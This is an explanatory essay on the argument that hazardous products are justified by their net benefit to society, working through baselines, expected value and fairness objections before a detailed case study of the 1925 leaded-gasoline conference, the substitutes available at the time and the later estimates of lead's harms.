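# Defending Hazardous Products by Their Benefit to Society

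## The net-benefit defense and the premises it needs

The net-benefit defense is the argument that making and selling a hazardous product is justified because its total benefit to society exceeds its total harm. Manufacturers have used it to defend fuels, building materials, pesticides and medicines. Similar reasoning appears in product-liability law, which determines when a manufacturer must pay for injuries its product causes, and in the cost-benefit studies governments do before regulating.

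In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American common law known as Restatements, used the rabies vaccine to explain why sellers of some dangerous products should escape automatic liability. The vaccine of that time quite often seriously harmed the people who received it, but rabies itself invariably killed. The Institute concluded that this justified selling and using the vaccine, provided that the maker prepared it properly and supplied proper directions and warnings. *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User* (The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, 2002) reprints the passage.

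The example is strong largely because the person who bore the vaccine's risk was the person it could save, the alternative was death, and nobody yet knew how to make a safe version. Even for vaccines, it can be hard to settle whether a safer version was possible. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, a suit over a whole-cell whooping cough vaccine, Ohio judges agreed that courts must decide case by case whether a vaccine is "unavoidably unsafe" but disagreed about this one. The majority found it unavoidably unsafe, and Justice Douglas dissented on that point.

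In its general form, the net-benefit defense is that making and selling a product is permissible if the total good it does for everyone (B) is greater than the total harm it does (H).

American regulators do the same subtraction. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advises agencies to look at net benefits, the difference between projected benefits and projected costs. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers to agencies' questions, explains that the size of this difference shows whether one policy is more efficient than another. The defense draws a moral conclusion from the same number, which requires further premises.

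### Why the defense has force

Almost every useful activity puts somebody at risk. Vaccines injure a few recipients, some patients die in operations they could have done without, cars kill pedestrians, and electricity starts fires. A rule against imposing any risk would forbid all of these.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether an act that creates a tiny probability of harm violates a person's right not to suffer that harm. If it does, nobody may drive in a town where anyone else lives, and a right that strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), "would make human society impossible". *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies to this objection. The first is that only risks above a certain size violate a right. Nozick had already found this unconvincing, because a tradition that counts the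 theft of a single pin as a violation sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, and so has no obvious reason to set one for harms that are merely possible. The second reply is that rights are not absolute. *Risk and Rights* takes a similar middle position, arguing that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom of action, but that an ethics built on rights cannot treat imposing risk as insignificant.

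Once we accept that a right against risk can be overridden, we have to say when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the exemption problem, and the net-benefit defense offers a simple, usable answer: the right gives way when total benefit exceeds total harm. Anyone who rejects that answer but still wants to allow driving needs another one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed reciprocity. One person may expose another to the risk of her driving because he may do the same to her, and an exposure is acceptable when it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving passes both tests, but a factory that gives its neighbors nothing but fumes could pass the net-benefit test and fail Hansson's.

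### One product against two baselines

To see how net benefit is calculated, suppose a firm sells a solvent for cleaning machine parts. Factories gain $100 million a year from it compared with having no solvent. Each year there is also a 10 percent chance of a leak that would do $600 million of harm to people living nearby.

Comparing a certain gain with an uncertain loss requires an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The expected harm is 0.1 × $600 million plus 0.9 × $0, or $60 million a year. Subtracting this from the gain of $100 million a year leaves a net benefit of $40 million a year, so the solvent passes the net-benefit test.

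Expected value is assessed before the outcome is known, so a year without a leak does not show that the risk was worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing under a single heavy load. If the engineers decline to reinforce it and the bridge happens to hold, a theory based only on actual outcomes implies that their decision was right, which few people would accept.

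Now suppose a second solvent is available. It cleans a little less well, so factories gain $90 million from it. But it is far less toxic, and an equally likely leak would do only $100 million of harm.

| Option | Yearly benefit ($ million) | Expected yearly harm ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solvent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original solvent | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Safer solvent | 90 | 10 | +80 |

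Compared with the safer solvent, the original brings $10 million of extra benefit and $50 million of extra expected harm each year, a net loss of $40 million. Compared with no solvent, it brings a net gain of $40 million a year. The result depends on the baseline, the situation with which the product's benefit is compared. The baseline may be no product at all or the best safer alternative, meaning another product, design or pace of development that gives much of the same benefit with less risk. A seller who cites only the $40 million gain is telling the truth but leaving out the comparison that matters to a buyer, a regulator or a neighbor.

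*Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for federal agencies from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, defines the baseline as the best assessment of "what the world would be like absent the action", including how markets are likely to develop. Market developments matter because products and technology can change even if the product being assessed is never sold. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, cites OMB's warning that an analyst who assumes fixed technology when change is likely will overstate both benefits and costs. Suppose that the safer solvent would have arrived after two years if the original had never been sold, and that the original's success kept it off the market. Compared with that baseline, society gains $40 million from the original in each of the first two years and loses $40 million in each year after that, for a net loss of $240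 million over ten years.

Clune (2024) explains in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that when an injured person claims a product's design is defective, some American courts have weighed all of the product's costs and benefits, while others have weighed only the marginal costs and benefits of the missing safety feature. The original solvent would do well under total weighing and badly under marginal weighing. The later Restatement (Third) of Torts moved toward the marginal comparison. Under its test, as given in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the alternative need not have been on sale, so long as an expert testifies that the maker could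 reasonably have adopted it at the time. Courts may also hold a maker liable without any alternative if the product is extremely dangerous and nearly useless.

### The seven premises

The choice of baseline is one of seven things that must hold before a positive sum can justify a hazardous product:

1. The benefit is real and as large as the seller claims.
2. The seller measures it against the right baseline.
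3. The sum includes all the harms.
4. Adding up gains and losses that fall on different people settles the moral question.
5. The people exposed have agreed to the risk, or do not need to agree.
6. Whoever does the sum deserves trust.
7. No possible outcome is so bad that averaging misleads.

Small errors in estimating benefit or harm can reverse the answer. If factories gain $50 million from the original solvent instead of $100 million, the solvent is worse than no solvent at all. The same is true if the yearly chance of a leak is 17 percent instead of 10 percent, because the expected harm rises to $102 million. A firm with no past leaks to count would struggle to tell those two probabilities apart.

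A net-benefit calculation can leave out harms for respectable reasons. Scientists guard more strictly against reporting an effect that does not exist than against missing a real one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this standard can serve policy badly. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect grounds the plane without waiting for proof, because a needless delay does less harm than a crash. If an analyst counts only proven harms, a suspected harm counts as zero. Testing before sale also misses some harms. Before airbags spread around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, until data from real accidents led to better designs.

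Removing a useful but hazardous product from the market can also cause deaths, and a critic who ignores those deaths makes the same mistake as a seller who ignores the people the product injures. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tells agencies to count countervailing risks, the dangers that a restriction creates, and gives the example of stricter fuel-economy standards that make light trucks less safe.

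The solvent's gains go to factories, but its leaks reach their neighbors, who are third parties, meaning people exposed to a product's risk who neither make it nor choose to use it. Economists have two ways of judging a change that helps some people and hurts others. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Selling the solvent is not a Pareto improvement, because the neighbors lose, unless the factories fully compensate them for the risk. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Compared with having no solvent, selling it passes, because the factories could pay out $60 million and keep $40 million.

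The test comes from two 1939 papers by the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. According to the entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor had in mind the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question outside the economist's competence. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that when a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. Adding up gains and losses in money avoids this contradiction if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies usually assume. That assumption is close enough to true for one solvent among many, but probably not for a product expected to reshape a whole economy.

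Even a consistent sum of costs and benefits may be unfair. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* objects that there is no basis for assuming that a $100 cost to one person is exactly offset by a $100 benefit to another. Philosophers make a related objection, called the separateness of persons. Minimizing expected deaths can also be hard to accept. It favors exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death (0.9 expected deaths) over exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 percent chance (1 expected death).

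A defender might reply that the people exposed accepted the risk, which is often true of a product's users but seldom of third parties. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts dangers that tend to fall on people without their choosing, such as those of liquefied natural gas facilities, with dangers that people choose more freely, such as those of a fatty diet. Requiring everyone's actual agreement would go too far, since any resident could then stop anyone from driving. The defender therefore has to explain why these particular people need not agree, and showing a total net benefit to society does not explain this.

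Calculating net benefit still requires judgment. An analyst has to decide how much evidence a harm needs before it counts and how much weight to give harms that arrive decades later. Shrader-Frechette (1998) notes in *Risk assessment* that the second choice raises the question of what future generations are owed. Critics have long complained that such choices hide value judgments that make risks look more acceptable than they are, and this complaint is stronger when the analyst also sells the product.

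Averaging is least reliable when the worst possible outcome is enormous. If the solvent's 10 percent chance of a $600 million leak were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $600 billion disaster, the expected harm would still be $60 million a year, but many people would regard the risk as far worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, which comes to 0.001 expected deaths, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, which comes to 0.0005. A decision-maker who goes by expected value must choose the second risk, because that rule gives no extra weight to large disasters. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a different kind of limit, under which it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. The probabilities of extreme disasters are also harder to estimate,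 because engineers can count how often a familiar valve fails but have no record of failures for a disaster that has never happened.

### The cases

Four historical products and one current technology raise doubts about different premises. Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead (TEL) to gasoline in 1923 to stop engine knock. At a 1925 conference called by the US Surgeon General, TEL's makers argued that the country could not do without it, which makes the baseline the central issue. Builders and shipyards used asbestos, a mineral fiber that does not burn, to protect people from fire, but workers who breathed its dust developed lung disease and cancer, often decades later. DDT, an insecticide, killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and its defenders have cited that benefit to support other uses as well. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused fewer stomach bleeds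 than older drugs but more heart attacks. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, cite cures, abundance and faster science as reasons to build systems that they themselves say could cause a catastrophe.

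## Leaded gasoline: the "apparent gift of God" claim of 1925

On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought manufacturers, physicians, health officials and trade unionists to Washington to discuss whether leaded gasoline endangered the public. Drivers had been buying the fuel since February 1923. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold the additive, and the chemical company du Pont manufactured it. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) contain the full speeches, including the companies' case for the product and their critics' answers that day.

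### Why engines knock

Charles Kettering, who ran General Motors' research and was president of Ethyl, began with the problem that the additive, TEL, solved. A gasoline engine draws a mixture of fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes it with a piston and ignites it with a spark. Raising the compression means leaving less space above the piston at the top of its stroke, so the piston squeezes the mixture harder. This saves fuel because the mixture burns more efficiently, less exhaust stays behind to dilute the next charge, and the hot gas touches less metal. Kettering said that cars of the time used only about 5 percent of the energy in gasoline.

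A high-compression engine running on ordinary American gasoline could knock at full load, such as on a steep hill, burning its fuel 60 or 70 times faster than normal. Much of the heat then went into the cylinder walls instead of pushing the piston, and the hotter walls made the next charge more likely to knock. Knock could damage the engine, and drivers who heard it thought something was wrong with the car, so manufacturers could not sell high-compression models.

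Kettering's researchers first stopped knock with iodine, at about 3 percent of the fuel, and then with aniline, at about 2 percent, but neither was available in large enough quantities. TEL worked at one-thirteenth of 1 percent, or roughly 3 cubic centimeters per gallon. Burning TEL left lead oxide on the spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that turned the lead into lead bromide, which left the engine with the exhaust and went into the street.

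Kettering believed that manufacturers could already build engines at least 50 percent more efficient, and that good engineering might double the mileage from a gallon. He expected the country to use 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year. If every car had gone 50 percent further on a gallon, the same driving would have taken 8 billion.

That saving depended on cars that nobody was selling yet. Kettering explained that Ethyl had to distribute the fuel widely before changes in engine design would be effective. In an ordinary engine, TEL could stop the knock but not deliver the large saving, which came from higher compression. Manufacturers could also use higher compression to make cars faster instead of more economical. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reproduces a 1927 Ethyl advertisement that lists more power on hills, quicker acceleration and less gear-shifting among the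 fuel's chief advantages. The list does not mention miles per gallon.

### The worker deaths of 1923 and 1924

TEL had already killed some of the men who made it. It is a fat-soluble liquid, so workers absorbed it through their skin and by breathing its vapor. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had led the search for the additive, told the conference that managers had watched for the usual signs of lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was seriously ill.

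Two workers died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio. Robert Kehoe, the physiologist who began monitoring the men there in June 1924, estimated that about 60 had symptoms. W. F. Harrington of du Pont admitted that men had died making TEL by each of the two processes the company had tried. The disaster that made the front pages was at Standard Oil's works at Bayway, New Jersey. According to Rosner and Markowitz, of the 49 workers there who worked with the additive, five died between 26 and 30 October 1924 and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

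Nobody had a reliable count of the victims. At the conference, Grace Burnham, director of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labor organization that studied occupational disease, reported 11 deaths and 149 poisonings. She seems to have counted 18 of the Dayton men twice, but she had no figures for du Pont after May 1924. The *New York Times* soon reported more than 300 poisonings at the du Pont plant. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, gives seven deaths at Bayway, ten at du Pont and at least two at Dayton.

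The companies replied that better equipment and stricter discipline had since made manufacture safe. Harrington said that du Pont had made about 1.75 million pounds of TEL by its older process since July 1924 without a serious mishap. Even if he was right, his claim covered only the danger inside factories. A study by the US Bureau of Mines had found little danger to the public from exhaust, but General Motors had paid for it and several leading scientists distrusted it. Cumming called the conference during that dispute.

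### Howard's argument, step by step

Frank Howard spoke for Ethyl and its parent companies near the end of the day. He first told the public health officials that their task was simple because they only had to decide whether leaded gasoline was a hazard. He said the companies had a harder problem and "can not quite act on a remote probability."

He then presented better motor fuel as essential to the country. General Motors made cars and Standard Oil refined oil, he said, and on these things "our present industrial civilization is supposed to depend." He recalled the remark that the Allies had floated to victory in the First World War on a sea of oil, and pointed out that the President had just appointed a committee on conserving petroleum.

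Howard said that after ten years of research by General Motors and five by Standard Oil, the companies had "this apparent gift of God", 3 cubic centimeters of TEL. He said it would cost almost nothing and make a gallon of gasoline go perhaps 50 percent further, or eventually 100 percent if the optimistic engineers were right.

Howard asked whether the companies should give all this up because some animals had died in some experiments. He thought it would be "an unheard-of blunder" to abandon TEL "merely because of our fears," and insisted that only proof of harm should stop its development. He claimed a "100 per cent record" for the fuel in its intended use. He also conceded that the experiments pointed to a possible hazard, said the companies did not know what their duty was, and asked the Surgeon General to gather and weigh the facts.

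The *New York Times* printed a different wording, quoted by Kovarik (1994) in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*. It reported that TEL had come to the industry "like a gift from heaven," and that the companies did not feel justified in giving it up just because it might be hazardous. This version kept the substance of the argument but omitted the word "apparent." Howard also dropped that word a few sentences later, when, according to the proceedings, he referred to "that gift of God."

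### From a large benefit to a burden of proof

Howard argued that because TEL was so valuable, the companies could keep developing it until somebody proved that it did harm. In an expected value calculation, the benefit has a more limited role. If B is the benefit, H the harm that will follow if the suspicions are correct, and p the probability that they are, selling is better than not selling only while p is less than B divided by H.

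A larger benefit therefore raises the probability of harm that a seller can accept, but the seller can accept certain harm only if the benefit is at least as large. If the benefit is worth 100 and the possible harm 500, the limit is a probability of 20 percent. Evidence that made the harm 40 percent likely would be far from proof, so under Howard's rule the companies would keep selling, even though the expected harm would be 200, twice the benefit. His speech gave a figure for the gasoline that TEL would save but none for the people it might hurt, so his listeners could not have worked out what probability of harm was acceptable.

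Howard also described the choice as one between keeping TEL and giving it up entirely. But the public health officials went on to propose only that sales stop until a committee reported, which they hoped would happen by 1 January. Waiting meant losing about seven months of benefit, and the large saving had not yet begun because the high-compression cars did not exist. A pause might have delayed those cars as well, but the loss would still have been far smaller than the one he described.

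Howard was right that suspicion alone cannot be enough to stop every product. Francis Patterson, who had headed industrial hygiene for the state of Pennsylvania, reminded the conference that painters and makers of storage batteries also faced lead poisoning, and that nobody proposed to abolish paint or batteries. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the best-known opponent of TEL, wrote privately that such a substance should not go into general use "until it is proved harmless." Taken literally, this rule would be as rigid as a ban on all risk, because no study can rule out every harm. Howard and Henderson each proposed a default answer to use while the evidence was still missing.

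### The replies

Most of the critics had spoken before Howard. A. L. Berres of the American Federation of Labor said the unions appreciated taking the knock out of a motor but cared more about "keeping the knock out of the human being." He said labor opposed progress only when it seriously injured people. He wanted the companies to stop selling the fuel until a full study was complete.

Burnham challenged the evidence that leaded gasoline was safe in use. She had heard of only 30 medical examinations among the 30,000 to 50,000 people who handled it. She estimated that about 767,000 workers, including drivers and garage workers, were directly exposed. After Howard's speech, she said that TEL "was not a gift of God when those 11 men were killed."

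Henderson explained why a lack of reported poisonings was weak evidence that leaded gasoline was safe. He estimated that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognize a slight case of poisoning from inhaled TEL. In Danbury, Connecticut, he had seen hat makers with mercury poisoning whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water, and their physicians had missed the cause. If nearly every physician would miss the illness, few cases would be reported even if the fuel was poisoning people. The surveys that the fuel's supporters cited had the same weakness. In Cincinnati, for example, health officials visited every filling station and asked the employees whether they knew of anyone made ill by the gasoline.

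Henderson also rejected Howard's suggestion that the companies had only just encountered the problem. He had letters, the earliest from March 1922, in which they asked him to investigate TEL. He had said he would do it if he could work freely, and the companies had let the matter drop. E. W. Webb of Ethyl answered that the company had commissioned studies from the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead.

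Howard's speech was most vulnerable to the argument made by Alice Hamilton, a Harvard professor and a leading authority on lead poisoning. She said lead is "a slow and cumulative poison" whose symptoms are usually hard to recognize. She knew of no lead trade that had been made entirely safe, even in factories with medical supervision and conscientious employers. An employer could at least control conditions inside a factory, but she asked how anyone was going to control the whole country. Her argument separated the workers' deaths, which better equipment might prevent, from the public's exposure to lead from traffic.

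Hamilton also doubted that the United States needed TEL. In 1916 British workers were coating warplanes with a varnish that contained tetrachlorethane, a solvent that poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. By 1917, Hamilton said, British chemists had found a substitute, even though Britain desperately needed planes. She thought American chemists could do the same in peacetime. Kettering himself had told the conference that alcohols and aromatic fuels such as benzol allowed high compression without knock, though he did not think they could be used for the great bulk of gasoline.

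The strongest evidence that leaded gasoline was already useful came from the Navy. Commander E. E. Wilson of the Bureau of Aeronautics said that gasoline with TEL was the only satisfactory aviation fuel the service had, and that its danger was small compared with that of fire or a crash. Henderson later said that the proposed halt need not affect aircraft and was meant to stop general sales to the American public. The Navy's argument therefore supported a small, valuable use but did not justify selling leaded gasoline at every filling station.

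Dr. Thompson of the Bureau of Standards made the companies' comparison most bluntly. He warned that people see immediate dangers more easily than industrial advantages that may matter more, and said that people dislike weighing "the life of a man against the life of a Nation," though he too wanted a thorough investigation. He was comparing a few dead workers with everyone who would gain from cheaper fuel. But if Hamilton and Henderson were right, the public would breathe the lead too, so the comparison should have counted the harm to the public as well as the benefits.

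### The vote and the 1926 committee

Matthias Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, and the public health physician Haven Emerson proposed that the Surgeon General appoint an expert committee and that distribution stop until it reported. Patterson moved to strike the halt from the proposal. Ethyl's representatives pointed out that they had already suspended sales, and du Pont had stopped production early in May at Ethyl's request. Howard was inclined to agree that the companies should not resume, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference telling them not to.

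The conference unanimously adopted Emerson's wording of the resolution, which called for a committee of seven and endorsed "as wise" the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily. It then agreed to Burnham's addition that the government should pay for the whole investigation and report the results to a public meeting with labor present. The resolution was not binding, because the Public Health Service could investigate leaded gasoline but had no power to ban it. Rosner and Markowitz date the company's announcement to the end of the conference, but the speeches show that sales had stopped before the conference began.

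The committee examined 252 men. In Dayton and Cincinnati, it compared 77 drivers whose cars had used leaded gasoline over two years with 36 who used unleaded fuel. It also compared 57 garage and filling-station workers in those cities who handled leaded gasoline with 21 who did not. The other 61 men worked in two factories with known exposure to lead dust. According to Kovarik, the investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

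Asking whether there were grounds for a ban placed the burden of proof on the fuel's opponents, and the study could not easily have met it. It covered a small number of working adults, for a short time, while leaded gasoline was still uncommon. The committee recognized these limits and warned that if the fuel became widespread "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us," and that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might, over a longer period, lead to poisoning or chronic disease. It urged Congress to fund further research under the Surgeon General. That research was never done, and the later studies came from Ethyl and scientists it employed.

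Sales resumed, and according to Kovarik, leaded gasoline made up about 90 percent of all American gasoline between 1930 and 1976. Henderson had predicted such widespread use a month before the conference. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech of 21 April 1925, in which he expected lead poisoning to "come on so insidiously" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

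### Counting the later harm

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They sorted blood tests of 11,616 American children aged one to five, which the government's national health survey collected between 1976 and 2016, into seven bands of blood lead. Because no nationally representative measurements existed before 1976, they predicted the share of children in each band for 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded gasoline sold, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993.

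They then converted exposure into lost IQ points. For each band, they multiplied the midpoint by the number of IQ points lost per unit of blood lead and by the number of people in the band, then added up the bands. The loss per unit came from an earlier pooled analysis of children in several countries.

Americans alive in 2015 had lost an estimated 824,097,690 IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points per person. More than 170 million of them, over half the population, had early-childhood blood lead above 5 micrograms per deciliter, the level that prompted clinical concern in 2015. The estimated loss was greatest for people born between 1966 and 1970, at 5.9 points on average. It reached about 7.4 points for the most heavily exposed children, enough to move some people with below-average scores into the range of intellectual disability.

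This estimate is uncertain, partly because the largest average losses fall on people born before 1976, whose childhood exposure was predicted rather than observed. The prediction assumes that blood lead tracked gasoline sales before 1976 as it did afterwards, although lead already in city soil may have changed the relationship. Evidence from other countries supports the assumption, since blood lead rose and fell with leaded gasoline at different times in different places. Measurements from the 1970s also make very high exposure plausible. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that screening programs between 1972 and 1975 found blood lead above 40 micrograms per deciliter in 11 percent of American children tested, though these children may not have been typical.

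The conversion to IQ has drawn criticism too. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the pooled analysis, which included her own data, had selected the measure of blood lead most strongly associated with IQ, and that the association might partly reflect family circumstances the analysis had not controlled for well. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, who originally included Ernhart, had agreed on that choice in advance, and that other studies had also found recent or lifetime-average exposure to be the better predictor. McFarland and colleagues think they may have underestimated the loss, because blood tests miss some of the lead that builds up in the body over time.

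The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and other sources, since a blood test cannot distinguish between them. McFarland and colleagues describe gasoline as the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, so it probably accounts for much of the loss, but they do not calculate its share. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* repeats the figure of roughly 824 million but attributes all of it to leaded gasoline.

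The IQ estimate shows how much the 1925 argument left out, but it cannot by itself show that leaded gasoline did more harm than good, because it does not count the value of the fuel saved or of the performance that drivers enjoyed. Howard asked for proof of harm from a record of filling stations and drivers, and the 1926 committee examined working men. The later IQ loss was in small children, whom the committee had not tested and who had no part in buying the fuel. The harm also took decades to measure, and under Howard's rule sales continued in the meantime.

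## Comparing a hazardous product with its safer alternatives

Howard's 1925 speech credited TEL with the whole saving that high-compression engines might bring. If another fuel could have run the same engines, TEL's real contribution was only the difference between the two fuels. Economists express this as incremental net benefit. If B and H are again the product's benefit and harm, and Bₐ and Hₐ are those of its best alternative, then:

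Incremental net benefit = (B − Bₐ) − (H − Hₐ)

The first bracket is the extra good the product does, and the second is the extra harm. For the two solvents, the result is (100 − 90) − (60 − 10) = −40, the same as before. The best alternative is the other option with the highest net benefit. Going without is always an option, with zero benefit and zero harm. A seller can therefore claim the full B − H only if no alternative is better than going without, which is why TEL's makers needed to say that TEL had no substitute.

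If two fuels prevent engine knock equally well, they are equally useful to drivers, and B − Bₐ is only the difference in what they cost to make and run. In that case, TEL was worth choosing only if the savings exceeded the extra harm it caused.

### What the companies knew about substitutes

In April 1925, a month before the Washington conference, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that TEL was "the only material available" that could give these results. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) compared that claim with Midgley's laboratory files, which the General Motors Institute opened to researchers in 1991.

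Kettering's team had worked on two kinds of antiknock. "Low percentage" additives, such as iodine and TEL, were added by the gram. "High percentage" additives, such as alcohol and benzol (the trade name for benzene), made up 10 to 50 percent of the fuel. In October 1921, two months before the team first tested TEL, Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol. He told the meeting that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages." Just after leaded gasoline went on sale, he privately advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific not to risk using it, and suggested a blend of gasoline, benzol and alcohol.

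Standard Oil was already selling a substitute. In September 1925, four months after his speech, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzol blends were "equal or superior" to Ethyl gasoline in preventing knock. He added that Standard's own blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that Ethyl could not replace it.

Kovarik concludes that there was "no truth to the claim" that alternatives did not exist. He is right about Midgley's statement, but Kettering had been more careful at the conference. Kettering doubted only that alcohols and benzol could serve the great bulk of gasoline.

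### Octane, supply and cost

Some later writers have accepted something close to Kettering's position. Kovarik quotes a 1986 textbook on lead toxicology, whose editors wrote that nobody had yet found a cost-effective alternative to lead. He also quotes Rosner and Markowitz, who wrote in 1989 that TEL made possible the automobile "essentially as we know it today."

Octane, the measure of a fuel's resistance to knock, gives this view little support. In its 1924 contracts with oil companies, General Motors promised that 3 grams of Ethyl fluid per gallon would match 40 percent benzene. Kovarik reports that 10 to 20 percent alcohol had the same effect. Better refining eventually did more than any additive. It raised gasoline by 20 to 30 octane points, while the usual dose of TEL added about 9. But refiners could add lead to the better gasoline too. In 1925, Howard thought the improved gasolines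 then on sale still knocked too much to justify Ethyl's 3-cent premium.

Supply was a bigger obstacle. T. A. Boyd, a chemist on Midgley's team, calculated that all the coal mined in the United States in 1920 would yield about 900 million gallons of benzol. Blended at 40 percent, that would have made 2.25 billion gallons of fuel, a little under a fifth of the 12 billion gallons Kettering expected the country to burn in 1925. Midgley had hoped that Ethyl would win at least a fifth of the market, so benzol could in theory have nearly met that target, but only if all the coal had been processed for benzol.

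Boyd also estimated that replacing gasoline entirely with alcohol would take 46 percent of the country's foodstuffs. A blend of 10 to 20 percent alcohol would have needed roughly 5 to 9 percent of them. Blending alcohol into a fifth of the 8 billion gallons of gasoline sold each year would have taken 160 to 320 million gallons, but American distillers made only about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol in 1921. Prohibition made expansion harder because officials feared that people would drink fuel alcohol. Even General Motors' laboratory struggled to buy alcohol.

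TEL was also cheap, costing less than a cent per gallon of treated gasoline to make and distribute. Alcohol from farm waste would have cost $2 a gallon by the methods known in 1921. Ford told a member of the Surgeon General's committee that a German firm was making synthetic alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10 percent blend would have cost 1 to 2 cents and replaced a tenth of a gallon of gasoline. Ford competed with General Motors, though, and the German plant made only 60,000 gallons a month.

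TEL was probably the cheapest way to raise the octane of most American gasoline in 1925, and no substitute was ready to treat all of it. Using TEL saved perhaps a few cents a gallon and the years needed to build benzol, alcohol and refining plants, much less than the 50 percent fuel saving that Howard claimed.

### What lead was worth by 1985

Sixty years later the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could estimate lead's value using evidence from working refineries. New American cars had carried catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, since the mid-1970s. Lead ruins the converters, so refiners had learned to make unleaded gasoline in bulk. EPA decided to cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.50 grams for the second half of 1985 and 0.10 grams from January 1986. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated the costs and benefits of the change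 for the agency in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*.

They used a computer model of the refining industry that found the cheapest way to meet the country's demand for fuel, and ran it once with the old lead limit and once with the new one. Because refiners had to deliver the required octane both times, the difference in cost measured what the missing lead had been worth to them. The difference was $608 million for 1986, in 1983 dollars, and fell to $441 million by 1992 as older cars left the road.

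Since 1982, refiners that used less lead than the limit had been able to sell their unused allowances to other refiners. These allowances sold for slightly less than the model had predicted, so the model probably had not underestimated lead's value to refiners.

| Estimated effect of the lower limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special schooling avoided | 600 |
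| Less pollution from damaged catalytic converters | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| Net benefit | 1,316 |
| Net benefit if lead also raises men's blood pressure | 7,213 |

The maintenance savings alone exceed the refining cost. Lead corroded exhaust systems and spark plugs and made drivers change their oil more often. By 1986, lead cost motorists as a group more than it saved them, even without counting its effect on health. Howard had defended TEL as a way to save fuel, yet EPA expected slightly better mileage with less lead, partly because the extra refining put more energy into the gasoline.

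Drivers kept buying leaded gasoline partly because it was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper. Unleaded cost refiners less than 2 cents a gallon more to make, and Schwartz and colleagues attributed the rest of the gap to the marketing strategies of filling stations. Some owners of newer cars also bought leaded for the lower price, and a 1983 EPA survey found it in 15.5 percent of the vehicles that required unleaded. Drivers who bought leaded got the lower price but bore only a tiny fraction of the damage it caused.

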